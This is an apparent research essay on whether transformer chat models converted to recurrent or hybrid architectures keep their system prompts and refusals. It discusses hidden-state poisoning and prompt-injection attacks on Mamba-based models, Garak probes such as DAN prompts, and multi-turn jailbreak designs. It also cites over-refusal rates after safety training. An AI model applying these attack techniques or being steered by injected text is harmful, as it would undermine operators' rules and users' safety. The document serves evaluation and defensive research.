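If each factor is 0.999, an instruction 2,000 tokens back keeps 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%, of its original weight. With a factor of 0.9999 it keeps about 82% at that distance, but only 13.5% at 20,000 tokens. Attention has no such factor. Its weights depend on how well the query matches each key, although a longer text divides the same total weight among more tokens.

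The model can still retrieve an instruction with a weight of 13.5% if C_t matches B_s much better than it matches the later tokens, so the weight is not the probability that the model obeys. But the lower the weight, the more easily other content interferes with retrieving the instruction.

### Why real models do better than this

In Mamba the decay depends on the input. For one entry of the state, with a learned constant a > 0 and a step size Δ_t that the layer computes from the current token, the two quantities are

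decay = e^(−aΔ_t), write strength = (1 − e^(−aΔ_t)) / a

When the step size is near zero, a layer keeps its state almost unchanged and writes almost nothing to it, which *Sessa* (2026) describes as freezing time. If a layer had a step size near zero on 1,900 of the 2,000 tokens and a decay of 0.999 on the other 100, the instruction would keep about 90% of its weight. The remaining weight depends on the sum of the step sizes since the instruction, and filler text need not add much to that sum.

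The same formulas also mean that a token that writes more to an entry of the state erases more of what that entry held, so a conversation full of important content wears down older content faster. Entries with a small a lose less, because they can take in new content while decaying slowly. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found a small number of such long-lasting channels. Mamba recalled the earliest and latest items in a sequence better than those in between. This is encouraging for system prompts, which come first, but less so for a rule that a user adds halfway through a conversation.

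Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Raje and colleagues' students, can be more selective about what it erases:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here S_t is the state, α_t is the general decay and β_t sets how strongly the layer writes. The term in brackets removes what the state holds under the new key k_t before the layer stores the new value. If the new key is perpendicular to an instruction's key, only α_t weakens the instruction. However, at most d keys of dimension d can be mutually perpendicular, so in a long text many keys must overlap, and writing under one partly overwrites what is stored under the others it overlaps with.

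Even a model that controls its decay perfectly can store only a limited amount. According to *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), the state size needed for reliable recall grows in proportion to the number of facts. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and reports average scores on six recall tests of 45.6 for the transformer, 32.8 for DeltaNet and 28.6 for Mamba-2. What a model loses may also depend on the content. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tried to reconstruct text from Mamba's state and found the greatest losses for mathematical tokens, organization names and non-standard dialects of English. A model might therefore be more likely to lose a system prompt that forbids discussing a named company than one that asks for a polite tone, although nobody seems to have tested this.

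Hybrids have a further advantage because their remaining attention layers can still read the original instruction. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that full attention at regular intervals is particularly important for long texts. But Hauzenberger and colleagues use only a short attention window in their student models, so a rule from 2,000 tokens back has to reach the current token through the recurrent state or by passing through several layers in turn. They leave stronger designs for long contexts to future work.

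### Why short training examples are a problem

A converted model learns its decay settings during distillation, and Wang and colleagues distilled on examples of only about 2,000 tokens. A layer with a decay of 0.9999 per token keeps at least 82% of every instruction across an example of that length, so training does little to make it decay more slowly. Instructions would fade substantially only in much longer conversations.

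Longer examples help the student only if predicting the end of a text depends on its beginning. A long web page seldom opens with a rule that applies to its last paragraph. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that linear-attention models can learn substantial recall when trained on it directly, but that standard language-model training doesn't reliably produce it. Some of the forgetting in converted models may therefore come from the training data rather than the size of the state.

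Raje and colleagues point out that an error in the student's generated text also changes its recurrent state, which then affects every later prediction. Without on-policy distillation, the student is not trained to recover from such errors, and in a conversation they would build up in the same state that has to preserve the system prompt.

### Finding a fact and obeying a rule

Hybrids often do well on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model reads a long text with an unrelated sentence hidden in it and must then retrieve that sentence. Wang and colleagues' 3B students, which kept half their attention layers, scored perfectly up to 10,000 tokens and did better than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their 8B students scored perfectly up to 16,000 tokens. Both lengths are well beyond the training length, but the attention layers may explain much of this performance.

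Raje and colleagues' student models matched their teachers on this kind of test at every length up to 32,000 tokens with a quarter of the attention layers. The best of six earlier conversion methods retained 68% of its teacher's accuracy. However, the student models' training included synthetic retrieval tasks of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, which require the same skill.

Obeying a rule is a different task from a needle test, in which the final question names what the model has to find. Suppose a pharmacy's system prompt tells the model to refer all questions about doses to a pharmacist, and twelve turns later a user asks how many tablets to take for a headache. The user's message doesn't point to the rule, so the model must apply it without being reminded. A student might repeat the rule correctly when asked about it and still break it when answering the question about tablets.

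Transformers also become less reliable at following instructions over long conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight attention-based models and one proprietary model in conversations of 50 turns. When the user gave a single rule in the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three rules from the start, it fell by 38%. Some of the decline may have occurred because the study used a sliding window when a conversation outgrew a model's context, which may have cut off the rule itself. *DIAL* (2026) also describes instructions that lose influence as attention to them weakens. A converted model that stops following a rule by turn 50 may therefore have lost nothing in conversion, and only a comparison with its teacher would show whether it had.

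There is some indirect evidence for hybrids. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten turns and found that, on average, they followed rules from the first turn as often as more recent rules. Four of the models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, which uses Gated DeltaNet in 75% of its layers and full attention in the rest, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Because the finding is an average over all 14 models, it could hide a weakness in the hybrids. The test was also easier than a real conversation because a stronger model had written the earlier replies. Replies that followed the rule would have reminded the tested model of it, and the tested model's own mistakes could not build up.

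Xu and colleagues also tested broader instructions, such as keeping a persona, in 1,471 tasks, 529 of which included a system prompt. The hybrid Qwen3.5 9B satisfied every requirement in 56.8% of the tasks, slightly more than the 55.4% for Qwen3 32B, an older and larger model that uses attention throughout. A hybrid can evidently follow complex instructions about as well as a transformer when its developers train it to. But Xu and colleagues do not describe any of the models as a conversion.

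A limited literature search found no test of whether a converted model still obeys a system prompt or an early user instruction many turns later, and no test of refusal over many turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) notes that common long-context tests focus on retrieval and reasoning over static documents, so good scores on them would not show whether these behaviors last through a long conversation.

The gap matters more for refusals that depend on earlier messages. If a user asks for a bomb recipe in the latest message, the student needs no stored instruction to refuse. But a user might mention wanting to harm a relative and, thirty turns later, ask which common medicines are dangerous together. The second message looks harmless by itself, and a student that had lost the first message would probably answer it. Forgetting could also make a student safer, since a jailbreak that depends on an elaborate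 role-play set up at the start might stop working.

Developers could reduce the risk by repeating the important rules in every turn. This would use extra tokens, and it would not restore what users had said earlier.

### Text that makes a recurrent model forget

An attacker can also cause forgetting deliberately. If a few tokens in a row produce strong decay, the product of the A factors becomes tiny and everything before those tokens nearly disappears from the state. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, call this hidden-state poisoning. They searched for six-token sequences that would do this in Mamba's first layer. After the most effective sequence, the state was almost the same with or without earlier text (a cosine similarity of 0.997).

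To measure the effect on answers, they gave each model the abstract of a scientific paper, then a short attack text, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first one. They scored the answers with

score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. The main comparison was between Mamba-2.8b and the transformer Pythia-2.8b, which have the same size and training data. Neither has had any fine-tuning. Jamba-1.7-Mini is a much larger, instruction-tuned hybrid with Mamba in seven-eighths of its layers, and SmolLM3-3B is an instruction-tuned transformer. The table gives the scores without an attack and the average over seven attack texts in ordinary language.

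| Model | Type | No attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | recurrent | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8b | transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba lost 62% of its score, but its accuracy fell only from about 62% to 55%, because it started not far above guessing. The loss is statistically significant for five of the seven texts. Pythia is poor evidence that transformers resist the attack, since it had almost no score to lose. SmolLM3 is better evidence, but its instruction training may explain some of its resistance. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size for a fair comparison.

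In a larger set of attack texts, one that imitated a finished reply lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points even though it said the information would be kept, so Mamba was not simply following a request to forget. A matching text that said the information had been deleted lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. If text that looks like the end of a reply weakens the state, normal turn boundaries in ordinary chat might do so as well. A student model trained on long conversations could learn to avoid this.

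An instruction's position also made a difference. A warning to ignore any request to forget, placed at the start of the prompt, raised Mamba's average score under attack from 0.091 to 0.120. A reminder just before the questions raised it to 0.165. The smaller gain from the warning is consistent with the attack having weakened it too, but the two instructions were worded differently and the model had not been trained to follow either.

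Jamba's near-perfect scores suggest that a hybrid can resist these simple attacks. However, one optimized sequence containing a special end-of-text marker reduced its scores to chance level. That sequence also worked against Pythia, which has no recurrent layers, so recurrence cannot fully explain the failure.

Le Mercier and colleagues then tested prompt injection, in which text inside a document tries to replace the user's task with another. Adding an attack text that combined several techniques raised the success score from 0.490 to 0.743 against Jamba and from 0.403 to 0.510 against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but lowered it from 0.272 to 0.165 against Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They take this as evidence of a weakness specific to recurrent layers. The evidence is less clear for attack text that only imitated a finished reply, which multiplied the success score by 1.46 for both Jamba and the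 70B Llama, which has no recurrent layers. The three models were also trained differently, so differences in their resistance to injected instructions need not come from their architecture.

Le Mercier and colleagues do not describe any of their models as converted, and they did not measure memory in conversations. Their results give a reason to test whether a converted model loses its system prompt when someone pastes in a hostile document, but they do not show how often this would happen or whether the teacher would do better.

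## Direct evidence on safety after conversion

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of refusal rates between a converted chat model and its teacher. The closest comparison is in a security study that includes Llamba-3B, one of the fully recurrent models that Bick and colleagues made from Llama, and a Llama model of the same size. The study's results are mixed, and the Llama model was not Llamba-3B's teacher.

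### Llama-3.2-3B and Llamba-3B under attack

Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with several kinds of Mamba model in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*. They used four attacks from Garak, a vulnerability scanner for language models. Garak is a collection of probes that each test for a single kind of weakness, and one run can send thousands of prompts (*garak*, 2024).

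| Attack | What the prompt asks for | What counts as a success | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI escape | raw control codes for a computer terminal | the answer contains the codes | 58 |
| Repeat | repeating a word such as "poem" forever | the model writes something other than the word or a refusal | 36 |
| Translation | a French translation, with a conflicting instruction hidden in the text | the answer contains the attacker's words | 64 |
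| Package hallucination | JavaScript code for some task | the code relies on a package that doesn't exist | 64 |

The prompt counts come from a revised version of the work, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026). Each model answered each of the 222 prompts 25 times, giving 5,550 answers per model. The temperature was 0.75, so answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run.

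Many of the prompts are near copies of one another. The translation prompts reuse three target sentences, and the package prompts put most tasks in four different ways. A model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others, so 64 such prompts hold less information than 64 unrelated ones. Llewellyn and colleagues therefore grouped prompts with similar meanings into clusters, and assumed that an attack has the same chance of success for every prompt in a cluster:

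x_i ~ Binomial(25, p_k) for each prompt i in cluster k

p̄ = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_S) / S

Here x_i is the number of successes in 25 runs, p_k is the success rate in cluster k, and S is the number of clusters. The overall rate p̄ counts each cluster once, however many prompts it contains. Nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, so they tried many values of S and gave more weight to those that fit the results better. They report p̄ with a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with 90% probability if the assumptions hold.

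This correction can change how two models compare. In the 2026 version, the ANSI attack's success rate as a plain average was 31% for Mamba-2.8b and 21% for the transformer Pythia-2.8b. With clustering, the rates were 26% and 24%.

When Llewellyn and colleagues grouped models by training data, which put Llamba-3B next to Llama-3.2-3B, Llamba was more robust to the repeat attack. When they grouped them by mathematical ability, Llamba was more robust to two of the attacks but less robust on package hallucination. Models with a Mamba-2 component, including Llamba, were the most vulnerable to instructions hidden in a translation task. Llamba's exact rates appear only in charts.

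None of the four attacks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model could resist all four and still explain how to build a bomb.

### Why the difference may not come from conversion

Llewellyn and colleagues conclude that distilling a transformer into a Mamba-2 model "altered the adversarial properties" of the models. This conclusion isn't well supported, because they compared Llamba with a Llama model that wasn't its teacher. Their appendix identifies that model as meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B, the base model, whereas Bick and colleagues distilled Llamba-3B from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and then, once the loss had stopped falling, from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

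The published Llamba materials could easily lead someone to use the base model in the comparison. The results table in the Llamba paper lists the teacher as "Llama-3.2-3B", omitting "Instruct" for brevity. The example code in *Llamba Models*, the page Cartesia published with the weights, also loads the base model's tokenizer.

The two models therefore differ in post-training as well as architecture. Llamba had three advantages that the base model lacked. It learned from two post-trained teachers, its training ended with four passes of 200 million tokens each on OpenHermes-2.5, an instruction dataset, and its MLP layers started as copies of the Instruct model's. In the experiments by Zong and colleagues, the MLP layers carried most of the transferable refusal.

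This difference alone could explain some of the results. In the repeat attack, a base model may drift into other text, which counts as a success for the attacker, while a model that has learned to follow instructions keeps repeating the word. A damaged student stuck in a loop would also look robust, because it too would keep repeating the word. Following instructions could, however, increase package hallucination, because a model has to write code before it can name a package that doesn't exist, and a model that follows instructions is more likely to write the code.

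Architecture may also contribute. With clustering, the repeat attack succeeded 58% of the time against Mamba-2.8b and 67% of the time against Pythia-2.8b, neither of which had any post-training. Llamba's weakness on translation tasks also appeared in models that had Mamba-2 layers from the start. But these results come from models trained from scratch, so they provide little evidence about what conversion did to Llamba.

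Running the four attacks on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would remove the largest confound, though the influence of the 70B teacher would remain. Garak also has probes that come closer to testing refusal, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to behave as if it had no rules. However, according to *garak*, well-aligned models may detect some or all of these ready-made prompts, so a safe teacher and a somewhat less safe student could both score near zero.

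### Refusal results and model cards

*Stuck on "A"* contains the only other direct remark on refusal, listing among its limitations that "refusal behavior under sampling is unstable". This presumably means the converted model may refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. The paper gives no numbers, and it can't show that conversion damaged refusal, because the teacher was a base model.

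No published work seems to report toxicity scores or jailbreak results for both a converted chat model and its teacher. Such results could easily exist without being well known, since there are many conversions. *Super Apriel* (2026), for example, lists Apriel-H1 and Jet-Nemotron alongside the better-known projects.

A user checking whether a converted model is safe would probably look at its model card, the page that accompanies the weights. Cartesia's card for Llamba lists results for all three model sizes on eight capability tests, but it has no safety results and no section on limitations. The card for an 8-bit version of the largest model, *Llamba 8B 8bit mlx*, is empty. Both cards are from Cartesia, and other developers may report more.

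The example on Cartesia's main model card has the model continue a plain sentence ("Hello, my name is") without a chat template. Refusal can depend on the prompt format, so a refusal test that copied this example might give a different result from one that used the chat format.

Developers publish safety tests for some hybrids that they don't present as conversions. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports testing a 7B reasoning model on 81,970 prompts. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, rated 98.19% of the final answers as safe but only 92.60% of the reasoning that preceded them. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, another hybrid, among the three safest of 32 models. These results show that a hybrid can score well on safety tests, but they don't show that safety behaviors survive conversion.

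Evidence from related changes to models suggests that conversion is likely to weaken safety somewhat. Distillation often weakens refusal even when the architecture stays the same, and *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) reports weaker safety after approximations that save computation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six pairs of models before and after distillation and reports that refusals of risky questions generally fell, but most models also gave fewer harmful answers. The highest rate of harmful answers fell from 17.77% to 7.61%. A test of conversion should therefore count harmful answers as well as refusals.

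### A direct test with four models

A researcher could measure the effect of conversion by giving the same prompts to four models. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | 4% |
| Teacher after further training on the conversion data | 92% | 4% |
| Converted model | 84% | 3% |
| Converted model after safety training | 96% | 20% |

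The first two models have the same architecture, so the extra training caused the drop from 95% to 92%. The second and third were trained on the same data but have different architectures, so replacing attention caused a further drop of 8 points. Safety training then added 12 points, more than making up for both drops, but the model now refuses a fifth of the harmless requests.

Without the second model, the researcher would see an 11-point drop and might attribute all of it to the recurrent layers. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) includes this kind of control for general ability. It compares converted versions of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, with unconverted copies that received the same data, number of updates and LoRA settings. The unconverted copies did better on every measure, so the extra training cannot explain the gap.

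For the control to work, the second model has to receive the same training as the student wherever possible. Raje and colleagues write that existing recipes typically combine some of three stages: aligning each new layer with the old one, distillation on fixed text, and continued pretraining on additional data. The alignment stage does nothing for a model that still has its old layers. Distillation does almost nothing if the loss is only the KL divergence from the original model, because a copy of that model starts with a divergence of zero. In a recipe with only these two stages, the second model would be nearly identical to the teacher, and the researcher could leave it out. The second model becomes important when the student also learns from other people's text or from another teacher, as Llamba-3B did.

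Even with this control, the gap between the second and third models has two possible causes. The second model only has to keep its refusals, while the third has new recurrent layers that must learn to support them. If the conversion data contain few harmful prompts, these layers may have had too little chance to learn, or they may be poor at handling such prompts even with enough training. Repeating the conversion with harmful prompts and the teacher's refusals added to the data would help separate these explanations.

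The fourth model shows whether safety training can restore refusal, and how quickly it does so may also indicate whether some refusal survived conversion. *Stuck on "A"* reports a quick recovery in another skill. After distillation, the student scored 28.8% on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, against about 50.6% for its teacher. Another 1,000 training steps on question formats raised the student's score to 41.3%, and the paper takes this as strong evidence that most of the relevant knowledge had survived. If a short period of safety training restored refusal in a converted chat model but not in a similar model converted from a base model, that would suggest that part of the teacher's refusal had survived.

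Testing only harmful prompts can make safety training look more successful than it is. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports on two safety-trained versions of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both scored 100% for safety on explicit harmful requests, but their over-refusal rates on harmless XSTest prompts were 41.2% and 36.4%, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

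### Choosing the prompts

WildJailbreak, a public dataset, would be a good source of short prompts. It contains harmful and harmless requests, some direct and others rewritten to resemble jailbreaks. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes using it to track refusals of both harmful and harmless requests during distillation. In one setup, a Gemma-3 teacher refused 32% of the harmless requests and its student only 10%, so imitating the teacher more closely would have made the student less useful. A converted model that refuses fewer harmless requests than its teacher may also have improved, provided it still refuses the harmful ones.

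That experiment left out prompts longer than about 440 tokens, which would be a serious limitation in a test of conversion. Hauzenberger and colleagues' xLSTM students can attend directly to the latest 512 tokens, so prompts that short would hardly test their recurrent memory.

The test therefore needs conversations with several turns. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) notes that researchers typically evaluate these separately from single-turn prompts because the two expose different weaknesses. Some conversations could put an openly harmful request after twenty harmless turns, while others could reveal a harmful purpose early and end with an innocent-looking question. The second kind is harder even for transformers. The two safety-trained reasoning models were less reliable when they had to piece together the harmful goal from fragments of a long text.

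Each long conversation should also have a short version without the filler. If the teacher refuses in both versions but the student refuses only in the short one, the student has probably lost the relevant information during the long conversation. All four models should receive the same prewritten earlier replies, so that differences in those replies don't affect the result. In a second run, each model could write its own replies, which would show whether its errors build up.

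The teacher and student also have to be compared under the same settings. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* includes an attack that supplies the opening of the model's answer. Against GPT-OSS-120B on the AdvBench prompts, the attack never succeeded when the model reasoned at length, but succeeded 35.2% of the time when it reasoned briefly. If the teacher and student used different reasoning modes, a difference like this could be mistaken for an effect of conversion.

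Software errors can also look like lost behavior. In the work behind *Stuck on "A"*, the new recurrent layers at first did not use their stored state during generation, so the text turned into nonsense from the second token on. This bug made the persona training appear to have failed in several tests. Before counting refusals, a researcher should check that the student gives the same probabilities whether it processes a text one token at a time or all at once.

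### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose the teacher refuses 95% of harmful requests and the converted model refuses 90%. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number of prompts per model is

n = [1.96 √(2 p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2))]² / (p_1 − p_2)²

Here p_1 is 0.95, p_2 is 0.90 and p̄ is their average, 0.925. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Filling in the numbers gives

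n = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025 ≈ 435

The standard part of HarmBench has only 200 prompts, so the researcher would miss the 5-point loss about half the time. Detecting a smaller loss, from 95% to 92%, takes about 1,060 prompts per model. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% again takes about 435. Testing three differences between the four models while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% raises that number to about 580.

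Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces these numbers. Prompts that both models refuse or both answer then tell the researcher nothing about the difference, so only the disagreements count. Let b be the share of prompts that the teacher refuses and the student answers, and c the share for which the reverse is true. The required number is

n = [1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

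In every row of this table, the student refuses 5 percentage points less often than the teacher.

| Only the teacher refuses (b) | Only the student refuses (c) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 155 |
| 6% | 1% | about 220 |
| 7% | 2% | about 280 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | about 440 |

The last row assumes the two models' refusals are unrelated, so pairing has no benefit. A student that shares most of its teacher's weights should agree with it much more often than that. But if the student's refusals change from run to run, as in *Stuck on "A"*, both b and c will be larger, and the test will need more prompts.

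Sampling several answers to each prompt helps with this instability, but 25 answers to one prompt usually give less information about a model's refusal rate than one answer to each of 25 prompts. If a model always refuses some prompts and never refuses others, repeating a prompt adds no information. Repeats are as informative as new prompts only if every prompt has the same chance of being refused.

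These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. Llewellyn and colleagues found that ordinary methods can overestimate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same range applied to a refusal test, the test would need about 570 to 2,400 prompts to provide as much information as 435 independent ones.

Testing more prompts gives a more precise refusal rate for one converted model, but another run of the same recipe might produce a model that refuses more or less often. Evaluating the recipe itself would require several conversions with different random seeds.

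### Checking the judge

Searching answers for refusal phrases is an easy way to identify refusals, but it is unreliable, as the RWKV-6 results showed. *SafeSteer* (2026) supplements the search with a language-model judge when evaluating a model that refused nearly everything, because the search produces both false positives and false negatives.

The judge also has to evaluate the whole answer. Shang and colleagues show their student model's responses to a request for tools that collect email addresses. After 250 training steps, it began with a refusal but then gave information about the tools. After 500 steps, it only refused. A judge given only the first sentence could have scored both answers the same.

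Converted models may also give some incoherent answers, which a judge can misclassify. The judge in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* can choose only between "answer" and "refusal". Suppose the teacher refuses 95% of harmful requests and complies with 5%, while the student refuses 90%, complies with 5% and writes nonsense in response to the other 5%. If a judge like this counted nonsense as refusal, both models would appear to refuse 95% of the requests. The judge therefore needs a separate category for incoherent answers, and another for answers that refuse at first and then comply.

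Llewellyn and colleagues avoided language-model judges, which they wrote would need thorough validation first, by choosing attacks whose success a program could check. To validate a judge for a refusal test, two people could label a random sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. The researcher should report their agreement with the judge separately for each model, since a judge that works well on the teacher's fluent answers may do worse on the student's. In a paired test, people can also read the answers to every prompt on which the judge rates the two models differently. In the second row of the table above, that would be only about 15 of the 220 prompts.

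## Whether conversion should require a new safety evaluation

The test described above is affordable, but current law rarely requires anyone to run it. As of October 2026, the European Union, California and New York all have rules that cover changed AI models to some extent, but none mentions replacing a model's attention layers. Which models and changes the rules cover depends heavily on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), and conversion needs very little of it.

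### Who becomes the provider of a changed model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, broadly the organization that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

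The act does not specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider. The European Commission takes the view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Someone who can neither learn nor estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

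The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative, a change that used less compute could in principle make the modifier a provider if it clearly altered the model's risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, describing modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the threshold. A developer who read only the FAQ would reasonably conclude that converting a model brings no new duties.

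The outcome also depends on who converts the model. The European Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after its main pretraining run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, including distillation, quantization and merging weights. If the original provider converts its own model, the result is probably still the same model in law. If that model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing it throughout its lifecycle, and this duty would cover the converted version. An outsider who does the same conversion below the threshold has no such duty.

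### The compute test applied to a conversion

The guidelines include a common approximation for the training compute of large transformers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, the forward pass takes about two operations, and the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, takes about four. In distillation, the teacher also runs a forward pass on every token, which adds 2 × P × D if the teacher is the same size as the student. The formula is less exact for a recurrent student, but the Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

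Suppose a developer takes an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and converts it by distilling it on 20 billion tokens, about as many as Hauzenberger and colleagues used for their four experts together.

conversion: 8 × (8 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP

pretraining: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The conversion uses 0.18% of the original compute, about 1/190 of the threshold, even though it may replace every attention layer. The result depends little on how the compute is counted.

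| Way of counting | Conversion (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Factor below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the teacher's forward passes | 1.3 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^23 | about 190 |
| without them | 9.6 × 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 250 |
| original compute unknown | 1.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 26 |

For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. The teacher's forward passes arguably qualify because the teacher's output probabilities enter the loss. The compute used to train the teacher does not need to be counted.

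The number of parameters cancels out when teacher and student are the same size, so the share depends only on the two amounts of text:

share = (8 × P × D_conversion) / (6 × P × D_pretraining) = 4/3 × D_conversion / D_pretraining

To reach one third, a developer would have to distill on a quarter as many tokens as were used to pretrain the original model, or 3.75 trillion in this example. A developer who chose conversion to save money would be unlikely to train for that long.

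Even a conversion above the threshold would not trigger a safety evaluation here, because the original model is far below 10^25 FLOP. The new provider would have only the ordinary duties about documentation, copyright and training data, and only for the modification. If the developer released the model under a free and open-source license and met the other conditions for the exemption, most of the documentation duties would not apply.

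The threshold matters more for larger models. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the model to be presumed to pose systemic risk under the act. Its provider would have to evaluate it for dangerous capabilities and test its safeguards. If the provider released the weights and an outsider converted the model on 20 billion tokens, the conversion would again use 0.18% of the original training compute. Under the one-third criterion, the outsider could publish the converted model without repeating any of those tests.

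### What a compute threshold captures and misses

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but has good reasons to use it. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate before they start. A modification that uses a lot of compute has probably involved a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and may have given the model abilities that the original provider could not have foreseen. Setting the threshold relative to the original model also avoids penalizing people who modify large models, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

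These reasons mostly concern gains in capability, and a conversion that uses 0.18% of the original compute is unlikely to teach a model much that is new and dangerous. The more likely problem is that the student keeps most of its teacher's abilities but refuses less often. Compute is a poor measure of that risk because a little training on harmless data can weaken refusal, and because the compute figure doesn't show whether the training data contained harmful requests or how many layers the developer replaced.

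For conversions, the threshold may even treat larger changes to the model as smaller modifications. A student differs most from its teacher just after the developer replaces the attention layers, and further distillation usually brings it closer. A careless conversion that stops early therefore uses less compute than a careful one and counts as the smaller modification. As recipes come to require less compute, conversions will fall further below the threshold whether or not they preserve refusal better.

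The Commission's underlying standard, whether a change significantly affects a model's systemic risk, would fit conversion better than its numerical criterion does. A large loss of refusals on requests for help with weapons could meet it. But no one can apply the standard until someone measures that loss, and a developer below the numerical threshold has little reason to measure it.

### Relying on the results for a similar model

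The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives providers of models with systemic risk a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Providers who sign the code agree to update their report on a model when a material change undermines their reasons for accepting the model's risks. A conversion that weakened refusal could be such a change, but the provider would first have to notice that refusal had weakened.

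The code also allows a provider to rely partly on results for another model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models unless they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The judgment of similarity depends partly on benchmark performance. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a related exemption, under which signatories need not publish summaries of their safety documents for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

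Converted models usually have benchmark scores close to their teachers', which makes them look like natural candidates for such an exemption, but those scores seldom cover refusal. If they were enough, a student could qualify as similarly safe without anyone having given it a harmful request. A comparison that included refusals, jailbreaks and long conversations would be much better evidence. If similarity also covers architecture, as it reasonably should, the provider would have to explain why replacing the attention layers does not increase the risk.

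### California's and New York's laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer.

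A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every report must include details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

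The act doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could therefore treat every conversion as a substantial modification while another ignored conversions that left benchmark scores unchanged. Both would comply as long as they disclosed their criteria and followed them.

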